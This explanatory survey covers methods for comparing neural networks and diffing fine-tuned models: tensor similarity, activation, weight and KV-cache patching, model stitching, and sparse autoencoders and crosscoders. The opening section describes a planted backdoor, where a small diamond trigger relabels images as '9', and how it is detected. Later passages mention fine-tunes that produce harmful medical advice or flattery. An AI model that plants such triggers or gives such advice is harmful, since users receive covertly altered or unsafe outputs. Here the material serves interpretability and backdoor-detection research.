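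### A backdoor that clean images don't reveal

The comparisons described so far depend on a sample of inputs, so they can miss a change that affects only inputs outside the sample. One example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a score called tensor similarity that needs no inputs at all. It works only for multilinear networks, which multiply weighted sums together instead of using ReLU. A layer of this kind calculates

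D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

where L, R and D are matrices of weights and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients describe the function completely. Different weights can give the same polynomial. Exchanging L and R, for example, makes no difference to the output. The method removes such differences before comparing the coefficients.

The result equals the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs, averaged over every possible input from a standard normal distribution:

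sim(A, B) = E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E‖A(x)‖² E‖B(x)‖²)

The weights alone determine these averages, so the calculation is exact and requires no sampling. A similarity of 1 means the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. For deeper networks, an algorithm works through the layers one at a time to avoid writing out the very long list of coefficients.

Suppose network A outputs x1x2 and network B outputs x1x2 + x3². If x3 is zero in all ordinary data, the two networks' outputs are identical on that data. Over normally distributed inputs, the average of A × B is 1, the average of A² is 1 and the average of B² is 4. The tensor similarity is therefore 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.5, which shows that the networks differ.

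To test the method on a real backdoor, the researchers trained a small network with one such layer to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training it after adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10 percent of the images and labelling those images "9". The network classified 96 percent of images with the diamond as "9", and its accuracy on clean test images was 81 percent.

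The experiment compared saved versions of the network from before and after the backdoor was introduced. The table shows the average similarity between versions from the same period minus the average similarity between versions from different periods. A larger difference means the measure separates the two periods more clearly.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
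| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on clean images barely revealed the backdoor. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond trigger revealed it most clearly, but an analyst would already have to know the trigger to do this. Tensor similarity was in between, and calculating it separately for each digit pointed to the affected class.

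In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and added the others one by one. When they later removed the 9, the similarity for that digit dropped sharply, and it recovered when they restored the 9. CKA on the logits showed a much weaker pattern.

These gaps don't translate directly into a test for two networks of unknown origin. The researchers knew when the backdoor had entered the training data and could group the saved versions accordingly. Any further training also changes the function somewhat, so an analyst would need to know how much tensor similarity varies between harmless training runs. Random inputs from a normal distribution look nothing like photographs or loan applications, so some differences the score detects may never affect a real case.

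Tensor similarity compares functions, so it ignores any internal reorganisation that leaves the outputs unchanged. The knowledge matrix also ignores such reorganisation, but it describes the function around one input, while tensor similarity covers all inputs at once.

The method works only on multilinear networks, which excludes ReLU networks and most current language models. The largest model tested was a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multilinear networks can perform about as well as standard ones, but a lender with an existing ReLU network would have to replace it with a multilinear one before using the method.

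## Exchanging activations between networks

A similarity score can show that two layers differ, but not that the difference affected a prediction. Two networks may differ in hundreds of activations for one applicant, only a few of which affect her logit. An exchange tests for an effect directly. The analyst moves one part of a network into the other, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the prediction shifts toward that of the first network.

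*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests CKA in this way. It compares a language model's activations with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. It then restores the activations from the run without the prompt in the five layers with the lowest CKA and, as a separate control, in the five with the highest. CKA passes the test only if restoring the low-CKA layers changes the output more.

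### Four combinations of hidden layers and heads

The simplest exchange suits networks whose neurons still correspond by position, such as two networks related by fine-tuning. The analyst splits both networks just before the classifier head and combines each network's hidden layers with each head. Two of the four combinations are the original networks, and the other two are hybrids.

The table gives the applicant's logit for the lender's original network and four retrained versions. Networks A and B are the same as before. In network D, neuron 3 becomes income − 3.9 and its head weight rises from 2 to 4. Network E has B's hidden layer and A's head.

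| Retrained network | Old layers, old head | Old layers, new head | New layers, old head | New layers, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| B | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| E | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.75 | +1.20 |

Changing only the head flips the prediction in A, and changing only the hidden layer flips it in B. In D neither change alone is enough, because neuron 3 has to turn on and the head has to give it more weight. In E either change alone is enough, so the flip can't be traced to a single part of the network.

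Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures how much the two changes depend on each other. If Y(layers, head) is the logit of a combination, the interaction is

[Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)] − [Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)]

The interaction is the effect of swapping in the new head on the new layers minus the effect of the same swap on the old layers. For a linear head, it equals (w′ − w) · (h′ − h), where w and h are the old head weights and activations and w′ and h′ are the new ones. It can be nonzero only if some neuron changed both its activation and its outgoing weight. The interaction is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in D, where neuron 3 changed both, and zero in E.

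The analyst should record the logits as well as the decisions. If a new head and new layers each added 0.15 to a logit of −0.25, the retrained network would accept the applicant but neither hybrid would. These decisions would match D's, even though the two effects are additive.

Before building a hybrid, the analyst has to match the two networks' neurons, because the hybrid's output is meaningless if the neurons are in a different order. For example, the lender's original network and a copy with neurons 2 and 3 swapped both give this applicant a logit of −0.25, but each hybrid of the two gives her +5 because the head applies its weights to the wrong neurons.

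### New heads on old layers

Training a new head on the frozen hidden layers, as in the experiment on robust networks, shows whether the layers still contain the information needed for the old answer, but it doesn't show whether the original head used that information.

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studies image classifiers fine-tuned on only some of the classes they could recognise. In one example, accuracy on the classes absent from fine-tuning fell from about 23 percent to 3 percent. The researchers then replaced the head with a rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average representation. Under this rule, accuracy on the absent classes rose after fine-tuning. The hidden layers had improved, but the logits of the fine-tuned classes had become too high relative to the others. Adding one constant to the logits of all the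 absent classes recovered most of the lost accuracy. The changes in the hidden layers therefore did not cause the wrong answers.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that learned several tasks in turn. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8 percent to zero, and a new linear head trained on the frozen layers brought it back to 41.5 percent. But new heads attached to two early blocks reached 66 to 67 percent, more than the network had ever achieved on that task. A trained head can evidently extract information that the network never used, so the head's success is weak evidence about how the network reached its original answer.

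One way to check a method for locating errors is to plant an error in a known place. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) used the image-and-text model CLIP to judge whether a classifier's hidden layers or its head had caused each mistake. For a normal ResNet-18, the method attributed 61 mistakes to the hidden layers and 84 to the head. After the researchers damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the hidden layers and 4,571 to the head.

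### Cutting a language model in the middle

The cut can also come earlier than just before the head. Zhou cut pairs of language models about 60 percent of the way through and combined the early layers of each with the late layers of the other. Each pair consisted of a base model and a further-trained version of it. Zhou gave both models the same text and let them continue it until they first chose different tokens, which is a prediction flip. Y was the logit of the further-trained model's token minus the logit of the base model's token.

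Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's late layers raised Y by 0.76 when they received the base model's early state and by 2.44 when they received the tuned model's early state. They made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22 percent of cases with the base state and 51 percent with the tuned state. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the early layers.

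OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, was quite different. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised Y by 3.43 when given the base model's early state and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. An analyst could not tell from the second number alone that the late layers work just as well without the changes training made to the earlier layers.

These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment, fine-tuning two sets of models to give identical responses in one of four formats. One set received the request in ordinary words, and the other received an invented code such as "::DAX::". With the codes, the interaction was 5.56 logits higher for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 higher for Llama 3.1 8B, and it was higher in all six pairs of runs. The size of the difference varied a lot, and two of the three Llama runs with codes still had negative interactions.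 So networks can learn the same answers from the same starting point and still differ in how their layers contribute to those answers.

Zhou's checks would be useful in other exchange experiments. Putting a model's own early state back into it reproduced its logits exactly, which rules out a programming error. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's before the exchange changed the average interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615, so mismatched coordinates don't explain the result. The interaction also stayed positive wherever Zhou placed the cut, from 40 percent of the way through the network to the last block. However, Zhou tested the hybrids only on single tokens where the models disagreed, not on whole answers.

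### Stitching independently trained networks

Independently trained networks need a map between their layers. Stitching runs an input through the early layers of a front network f, applies a small trained map T, and passes the result to the later layers of an end network g:

stitched output = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

Both networks stay frozen, and only T is trained. It is usually an affine map, T(h) = Wh + b. In convolutional networks, the same map applies at every position in the image. A more powerful map could solve the task by itself, and then we would learn little about f from the result.

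With networks of the same design, researchers usually cut both at the same depth and repeat the test at each depth. Similarity scores are a poor guide to which layers will stitch well. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of a set of good stitches between a small and a large image model each score would have selected. The result was 5.5 percent for CKA, 33.3 percent for the error of a linear map between the layers, and 88.9 percent for a score that compares the predicted probabilities of simple classifiers trained on each layer. *KLAS* aimed to build accurate networks that need little compute, which may require different cuts from those that best explain a disagreement.

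*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train T. Direct matching makes T(f_early(x)) as close as possible to g's activations for x. Task loss matching trains T so that the stitched network outputs either the correct labels or g's predictions. Researchers usually report the stitched network's accuracy divided by g's.

The choice of loss matters a great deal. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) used ten ResNet-18 classifiers to test whether each method rates a layer as most similar to itself and whether it identifies the corresponding layer in another network. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

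| Method | Same layer, same network | Corresponding layer, other network |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching with task loss | 63.75 | 35.28 |
| Stitching with direct matching | 100 | 66.39 |
| Error of the direct match | 100 | 92.50 |
| CKA | 100 | 96.11 |

With task loss, more than a third of the layers stitched better to some other layer of their own network than to themselves. (None of the methods matched corresponding layers well in vision transformers, where the best score was 35 percent.) To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations that a layer would not normally produce. The detectors could usually separate the output of a task-trained map from g's ordinary activations almost perfectly. The map produced unusual activations that happened to make g's later layers give the right answer. This happened even in some cases where a layer was stitched to itself and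 T initially left activations unchanged.

Stitching a network to itself is therefore an essential control. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests another control, which uses an untrained front network. If that stitch also works, T is doing much of the learning.

To study why f and g disagree about one applicant, an analyst could fit T by direct matching on other applicants, then pass f's representation of this applicant through T into g's later layers. If those layers now give f's answer, the disagreement probably arose before the cut. This result is convincing only if the stitched network agrees with g about nearly all the applicants on whom f and g agree. Otherwise, the poor fit of T could have caused the change in g's answer.

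### Networks that stitch but use different evidence

A successful stitch doesn't show that two networks rely on the same evidence. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify plain coloured images by colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later ones and trained the map between them only on the colour images. The hybrid classified colour images containing no digits with 100 percent accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99 percent on digits.

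Less artificial networks gave similar results. A stitch from an ImageNet classifier into a network that recognises birdsong sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4 percent accuracy at the last cut, while the birdsong network was 78.0 percent accurate on birdsong. Random vectors, grouped in one cluster per class, could also replace the front network. Stitched into a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, they gave 100 percent accuracy. Stitching doesn't work everywhere, though, since the same kind of vectors gave less than 5 percent in the first two positions.

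Smith and colleagues think clustering explains most of this. If the front layer places each class in its own tight cluster, an affine map can usually move each cluster to a region where g predicts the class given by the training labels. In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself with every label raised by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers. The map was connecting the evidence to the answer. A lender's network has only two outcomes, so its map needs to do even less.

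A failed stitch is also ambiguous. Balogh and Jelasity consider task loss a suitable way to show that two layers are *not* functionally similar, since even a map trained for accuracy could not connect them. Smith and colleagues object that training may have failed to find a good map.

### Inputs that one network represents identically

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* responds to this criticism by training the map on substitute images like those of Nanda and colleagues, which the front network represents almost exactly as it represents real ones. The map is trained to match the end network's responses to these substitutes, but the test uses ordinary images.

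This helps, for example, when the front network's layer computes |x| and the end network's layer computes x, where x is a single number. If all ordinary inputs are positive, a map that copies the value is perfect, so normal stitching reveals no difference. But the front network represents 2 and −2 identically. If half of the substitutes for 2 are −2 and the rest are 2, the end network's responses to them average zero, so the map with the smallest squared error sends their shared representation to zero. The stitched network then fails on the ordinary input 2 as well.

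The main experiment stitched four front networks into the same CIFAR-10 classifier:

- the classifier itself
- a copy trained from different starting weights
- a network that learned its features without labels and then received supervised training of its head
- a network trained on images in which the colour of one added pixel gave away the class

The pixel network did only slightly better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it clearly relied on different evidence. The score compared the class probabilities of the stitched network and the end network on each image, averaged over three runs. When the map was trained in the ordinary way, all four front networks scored highly in the deep layers. With the substitutes, the score fell further at each step down the list, and it quickly reached chance for the pixel network.

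The method also reduced another fault, in which the map learns to use a clue that was absent from both networks' training data. The researchers stitched two networks trained without such a clue, using images to which they had added pixels whose colour indicated the class. Ordinary stitches relied on these pixels, but stitches trained on substitutes mostly did not.

Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that adversarially robust and ordinary networks are functionally similar. The new method detected differences between them and gave the highest similarity for pairs of robust networks. No independent measure of "true" functional similarity exists to show which result is right, and all the experiments used image classifiers. The method also requires a loss that includes the end network's responses, because training the map on the correct labels alone gave the same misleadingly high scores as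 before.

### Copying one component at a time

Exchanging whole blocks of layers narrows a flip down only roughly. Cross-model activation patching tests smaller parts:

1. Run the same input through both networks and record the activations and logits.
2. Choose a component, such as a neuron or a layer.
3. Run the input through the target network again, but replace that component's activation with the one from the source network. Let all the later layers recalculate.
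4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the source network's.

*Test, then Route* (2026) gives the share of the gap recovered as

R = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_source − LD_target)

where LD is the difference between the logits of two answers. That study copies activations between two prompts in one model, but the formula works equally well for two networks and one input. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it closes the gap. It can be negative or greater than 1, and it becomes unstable when the two networks have nearly the same logits.

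For the lender, copying neuron 3's activation from network B into the original raises the logit from −0.25 to +0.75, so R is 1. Copying it from network C raises the logit only to −0.23, so R is 0.02/0.47, or about 4 percent. R therefore differs between B and C, although their activation patterns are the same. In network A, where only the head changed, every patch has an R of 0.

A patch can also change the answer by disrupting the model's computation, so *Test, then Route* counts a flip only if the model still gives the two possible answers a combined probability of at least 30 percent.

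### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why training a language model on arithmetic makes it better at an unrelated task. In that task, the model reads where seven objects are ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and must complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The researchers compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it.

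The researchers first looked for the circuit in Llama-7B, considering only attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. The first group collects information about each part of the text, the second finds the position of the correct object, the third passes that position on, and the fourth uses it to retrieve the object's name. The researchers then tested the same heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers (chance is 14%).

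| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through small added matrices (LoRA) | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. Each group also had the same function in every model. When the researchers copied the outputs of the name-fetching group from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned models' level. Copying the outputs of the group that passes on the position also raised accuracy considerably.

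Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism rather than replacing it. The patches support this, because Llama's remaining layers could use the new activations without any trained map. But the mechanism also grew. When they searched for the circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 attention heads, including roughly all of the original 72. The result covers only one task, and Wang, Hu and colleagues' circuit analysis showed that a list of the attention heads involved can miss changes in their connections.

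It also does not show that fine-tuning improved the name-fetching attention heads themselves, because copying their outputs carries over the effects of every change in earlier layers.

### Copying weights to find where a change began

Exchanging activations doesn't always show which neuron's weights changed. Suppose a network has two neurons in a chain. For an input of 1, the first neuron outputs 1, the second doubles it, and the network subtracts 3 to get a logit of −1. Retraining doubles the first neuron's weight, so the activations become 2 and 4 and the logit becomes +1. Copying the second neuron's new activation into the old network raises the old logit to +1, even though that neuron's weights never changed. Copying its weights has no effect because they are the same in both networks, while copying the first neuron's weights also raises the logit to +1.

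In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to pairs of base and instruction-tuned language models. They kept the input fixed and copied the weights of one attention head or neuron at a time from the tuned model into the base model. They then measured how closely the base model's activations at a chosen layer aligned with a direction that represents an instruction such as "write in capital letters", rather than measuring a logit. They calculated the share recovered with the same formula as R.

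Activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers. In further tests on the capital-letters task, removing a few of the middle-layer attention heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons produce the signal and the attention heads gather and route it. They also traced the inputs of the top 20 attention heads backwards and found that weight patching had selected, on average, about 35 percent of the neurons they reached.

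Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model with this method would take about 20 days on three graphics cards. An approximation based on gradients took 28 seconds, but only 49 percent of its top 1,000 neurons matched the exact method's. Patching one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that work only as a group. Such groups seem to be common here, since removing a modest number of early neurons caused a sudden collapse that no single neuron explained. Sun and colleagues studied only six instructions because they could not find a reliable direction for the others.

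### Copying the cache to find when a change takes effect

A language model's answer depends on how it processed the prompt and on how it chooses each new token. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separates these two effects. In each attention layer, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token, and later tokens draw on this KV cache. Loos and Eberle had the base model write an answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model write one using the base model's cache. They tested 12 fine-tuned behaviours in each of three models, copying the cache for all but the last prompt token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer.

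The results fall roughly into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model works without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache gives the base model the behaviour | answering in German, refusing, lowercase, harmful advice, flattery; step-by-step reasoning on the two Qwen models | step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| Cache is not enough | harmful advice on Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | extracting records, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

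For the behaviours in the top left, fine-tuning mainly changed how the model processes the prompt. For example, the Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time. The base model never gave misaligned answers by itself, but it gave them 4.8 percent of the time with the full cache. The skills in the bottom right depended mostly on the new weights while the model was writing the answer.

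Loos and Eberle also extended the copied cache one token at a time. Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the markers that separate the parts of a chat, which were the same in every training example. Activation patching at a single layer could easily miss this effect, because it can span many layers at a few positions.

The fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache when the learning rate was higher or when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of just small added matrices. In the sentence-parsing task, they repeated themselves endlessly in 17 to 41 percent of answers when the base model supplied the whole cache.

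### Hybrids with effects of their own

Repetition is easy to notice, but a hybrid can also give plausible results that neither network would. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In one case, the fine-tuned model scored −0.04, but the base model scored −0.48 after receiving some of the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 12, far overshooting the score the patch was meant to reproduce. An R well above 1 is a sign of this problem, but an R between 0 and 1 doesn't rule it out.

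Later components can also compensate for a patch and hide a real cause. Suppose two networks compute a logit of a + b − 0.5, where neuron b comes one layer after neuron a. In the old network both neurons are off, so the logit is −0.5. In the new network a is 1 and b has a pre-activation of 1 − a, which is 0, so b is off and the logit is +0.5. Copying the old value of a into the new network raises b to 1, so the logit stays at +0.5 even though a accounts for the entire difference between the two networks' logits.

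Patching in the other direction, from the new network into the old one, reveals the cause. In the old network, b has a pre-activation of −a, so copying in the new value of a leaves b off and raises the logit to +0.5. The analyst could also replace a in the new network while holding b at zero, which lowers the logit to −0.5.

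## Features that two networks share or do not share

Patching a neuron's activation from one network into another can show that the neuron caused a prediction to flip. In a language model this may still not explain much, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cake recipes and legal disclaimers. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons.

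Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 1 activates for the first and third features, and neuron 2 activates for the second and third. Activations of (3, 4) could mean that the third feature has a strength of 5, or that the first has a strength of 3 and the second a strength of 4.

A sparse autoencoder chooses between such explanations by favouring the one with less total feature strength. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths f, called the code, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the code:

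f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and the number of features m is usually much larger than the number of neurons. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

In the example, both explanations rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the third feature alone. This assumes that only a few features are active at once. The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards, mostly from the texts that activate it most strongly.

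### Stable activations and unstable features

An analyst can apply an autoencoder trained on one model to a fine-tuned version of that model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model that already followed instructions. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, each on a different task, and ran the same test texts through the original and each copy. For each token, Chopra calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, and between the codes that an autoencoder with 262,144 features produced from those activations. The table shows the averages for an early and a late layer.

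| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning. (The paper's introduction gives the lowest figure as 0.509 instead of 0.557.)

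A cosine of 0.96 between two activation vectors is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. If the vectors have equal length, their difference is 28 percent as long as either one. A high cosine can also come from a large component that every input shares. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but an autoencoder that first subtracts the shared (10, 0) might assign them two different features, and the cosine between the codes would then be 0. The codes would differ because the activations really do differ, despite their high cosine.

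An autoencoder can also exaggerate a small difference. The autoencoders in this study set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a shift from 1.01 to 0.99 turns the feature off.

Chopra is right that any change in the code reflects a real change in the activations, since the autoencoder stays frozen. But the autoencoder learned its features only from the original model, so they may describe the new activations badly, and the study doesn't report how well it reconstructs them. Earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, doesn't settle the question. Chopra cites it as evidence that reconstruction is fragile after fine-tuning, while Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, cite it as evidence that autoencoders largely transfer.

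The study shows that a high cosine between activations can't rule out internal change, but the features' cosine of 0.557 doesn't measure how much the model's concepts changed. A useful control would be to add random noise to the original activations until their cosine with the noise-free versions falls to 0.96, then measure how far the features' cosine falls.

Chopra's conclusion that training to refuse harmful requests affects early layers most looks doubtful. It is based on 30 features flipping in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. The method collects ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts represent only three directions and one. In the table above, the refusal model changed much more in layer 22 than in layer 7, as the other models did.

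### One code and two decoders

Training a separate autoencoder on each model avoids the problem of fit but creates another. As *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out, separately learned sets of features can't be compared directly. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder to solve this. For a base model A and a fine-tuned model B, it works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations a and b at a chosen layer.
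2. Combine them into one code: f = ReLU(W_A a + W_B b + bias).
3. Rebuild each model's activations from that code with a separate decoder. Feature i has the decoder vector d_i^A in one model and d_i^B in the other.
4. Adjust all the weights to minimise ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

After training, the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors show how much each model uses it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the relative size as

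r_i = ½ [1 + (‖d_i^B‖ − ‖d_i^A‖) / max(‖d_i^A‖, ‖d_i^B‖)]

A feature counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if r is at least 0.9, exclusive to the base model if r is at most 0.1, and shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a feature whose decoder vector has length 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model has an r of 0.95, so it counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

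Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative sizes in the two models formed three clear clusters, one of shared features and two of features exclusive to one model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, most with no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

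The single code limits how well a crosscoder can explain flips, because it gives a feature the same strength in both models on every input. For example, one shared feature can't represent the difference if "high debt relative to income" is on for an applicant in one network and off in the other. In the simulations in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, features that were often active in only one of the two models came out as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

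### Exclusive features that the penalty invents

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive when both models have it.

A feature that both models share can look exclusive to one of them because of an effect called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. For each model, if the true length is c and the decoder uses s, the loss is (c − s)² + λs. This is lowest at s = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the decoder lengths are 0.7 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The true lengths would give a relative size of 0.85, which is below the cutoff for counting a feature as exclusive.

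The other is latent decoupling, in which a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature together represent a concept that both models share. Suppose the concept adds a vector of length 1 in both models. One shared feature incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two separate features that are always active together incur the same penalty, λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1), and reconstruct the activations equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the shared feature.

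To address this, they use BatchTopK, an existing method that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero feature activations. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the nk strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink decoder vectors, and a pair of exclusive features now counts twice as much toward the limit as one shared feature.

They also devised a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β_A/β_B is near 0 if the base model really lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.3. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed shows which of the two faults occurred.

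On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. The 3,176 most chat-specific features of the BatchTopK crosscoder did much better. Many were easy to interpret, such as one that activates when a user says something false and several that activate for different reasons for refusing.

To test whether these features affect the output, Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own. They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Using all the features closed 78 percent of the gap on the first nine tokens they measured. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features, the half with the highest relative size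 closed 50 percent and the other half closed 6 percent. With the original crosscoder, a feature's relative size did not predict its effect.

Over whole answers, all the features together closed 59 percent of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. A list of crosscoder features can therefore leave out much of what changes the output.

An opposite bias favours shared features when there are too few features for everything the models represent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in both models. Under this bias, training learns an exclusive feature only if it covers many contexts. In their models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated texts. The exclusive features became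 easier to interpret when about 10,000 of the 250,000 features were reserved for shared content and given a much lower penalty.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Many features had decoder vectors of similar length in both models, but the cosine between the two vectors was near zero. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimates how much structure the models share. This evidence is weak if the models were trained independently, because their neurons wouldn't correspond and even a truly shared feature would usually have decoder vectors that point in unrelated directions.

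### Autoencoders trained on the difference

To compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, an analyst can subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) sets up both this method and a crosscoder for a small model, SmolLM2-360M. The crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers as input, 960 from each version of the model. The difference autoencoder takes only the 960 differences, so it doesn't need any features to represent what stayed the same.

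*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), a follow-up by the team that corrected the crosscoder, compared a difference autoencoder with the crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. The difference autoencoder closed 88 percent of the KL gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30 percent. For the crosscoder, both figures were 60 percent. Each method's two figures needn't add up to 100 because the later layers are nonlinear. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82 percent of the gap, so its advantage doesn't come from having more features.

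The difference between two models' activations doesn't show whether both models activate a feature. A difference of +1 along some direction could mean that only the fine-tuned model activates the feature, or that both do and the fine-tuned model activates it more strongly. The analyst has to look at the original activations to find out which.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change only a few features, and those may be active on few inputs. An ordinary crosscoder can ignore them and still reconstruct almost everything. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to prevent this. They reserve 20 percent of the features for shared content and leave the rest for differences. They also add a term to the loss:

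‖(b − a) − Σ f_i (d_i^B − d_i^A)‖²

where the sum includes only the non-shared features. Finally, they have the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, and run both models on all the answers. This gives the crosscoder more text in which the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear.

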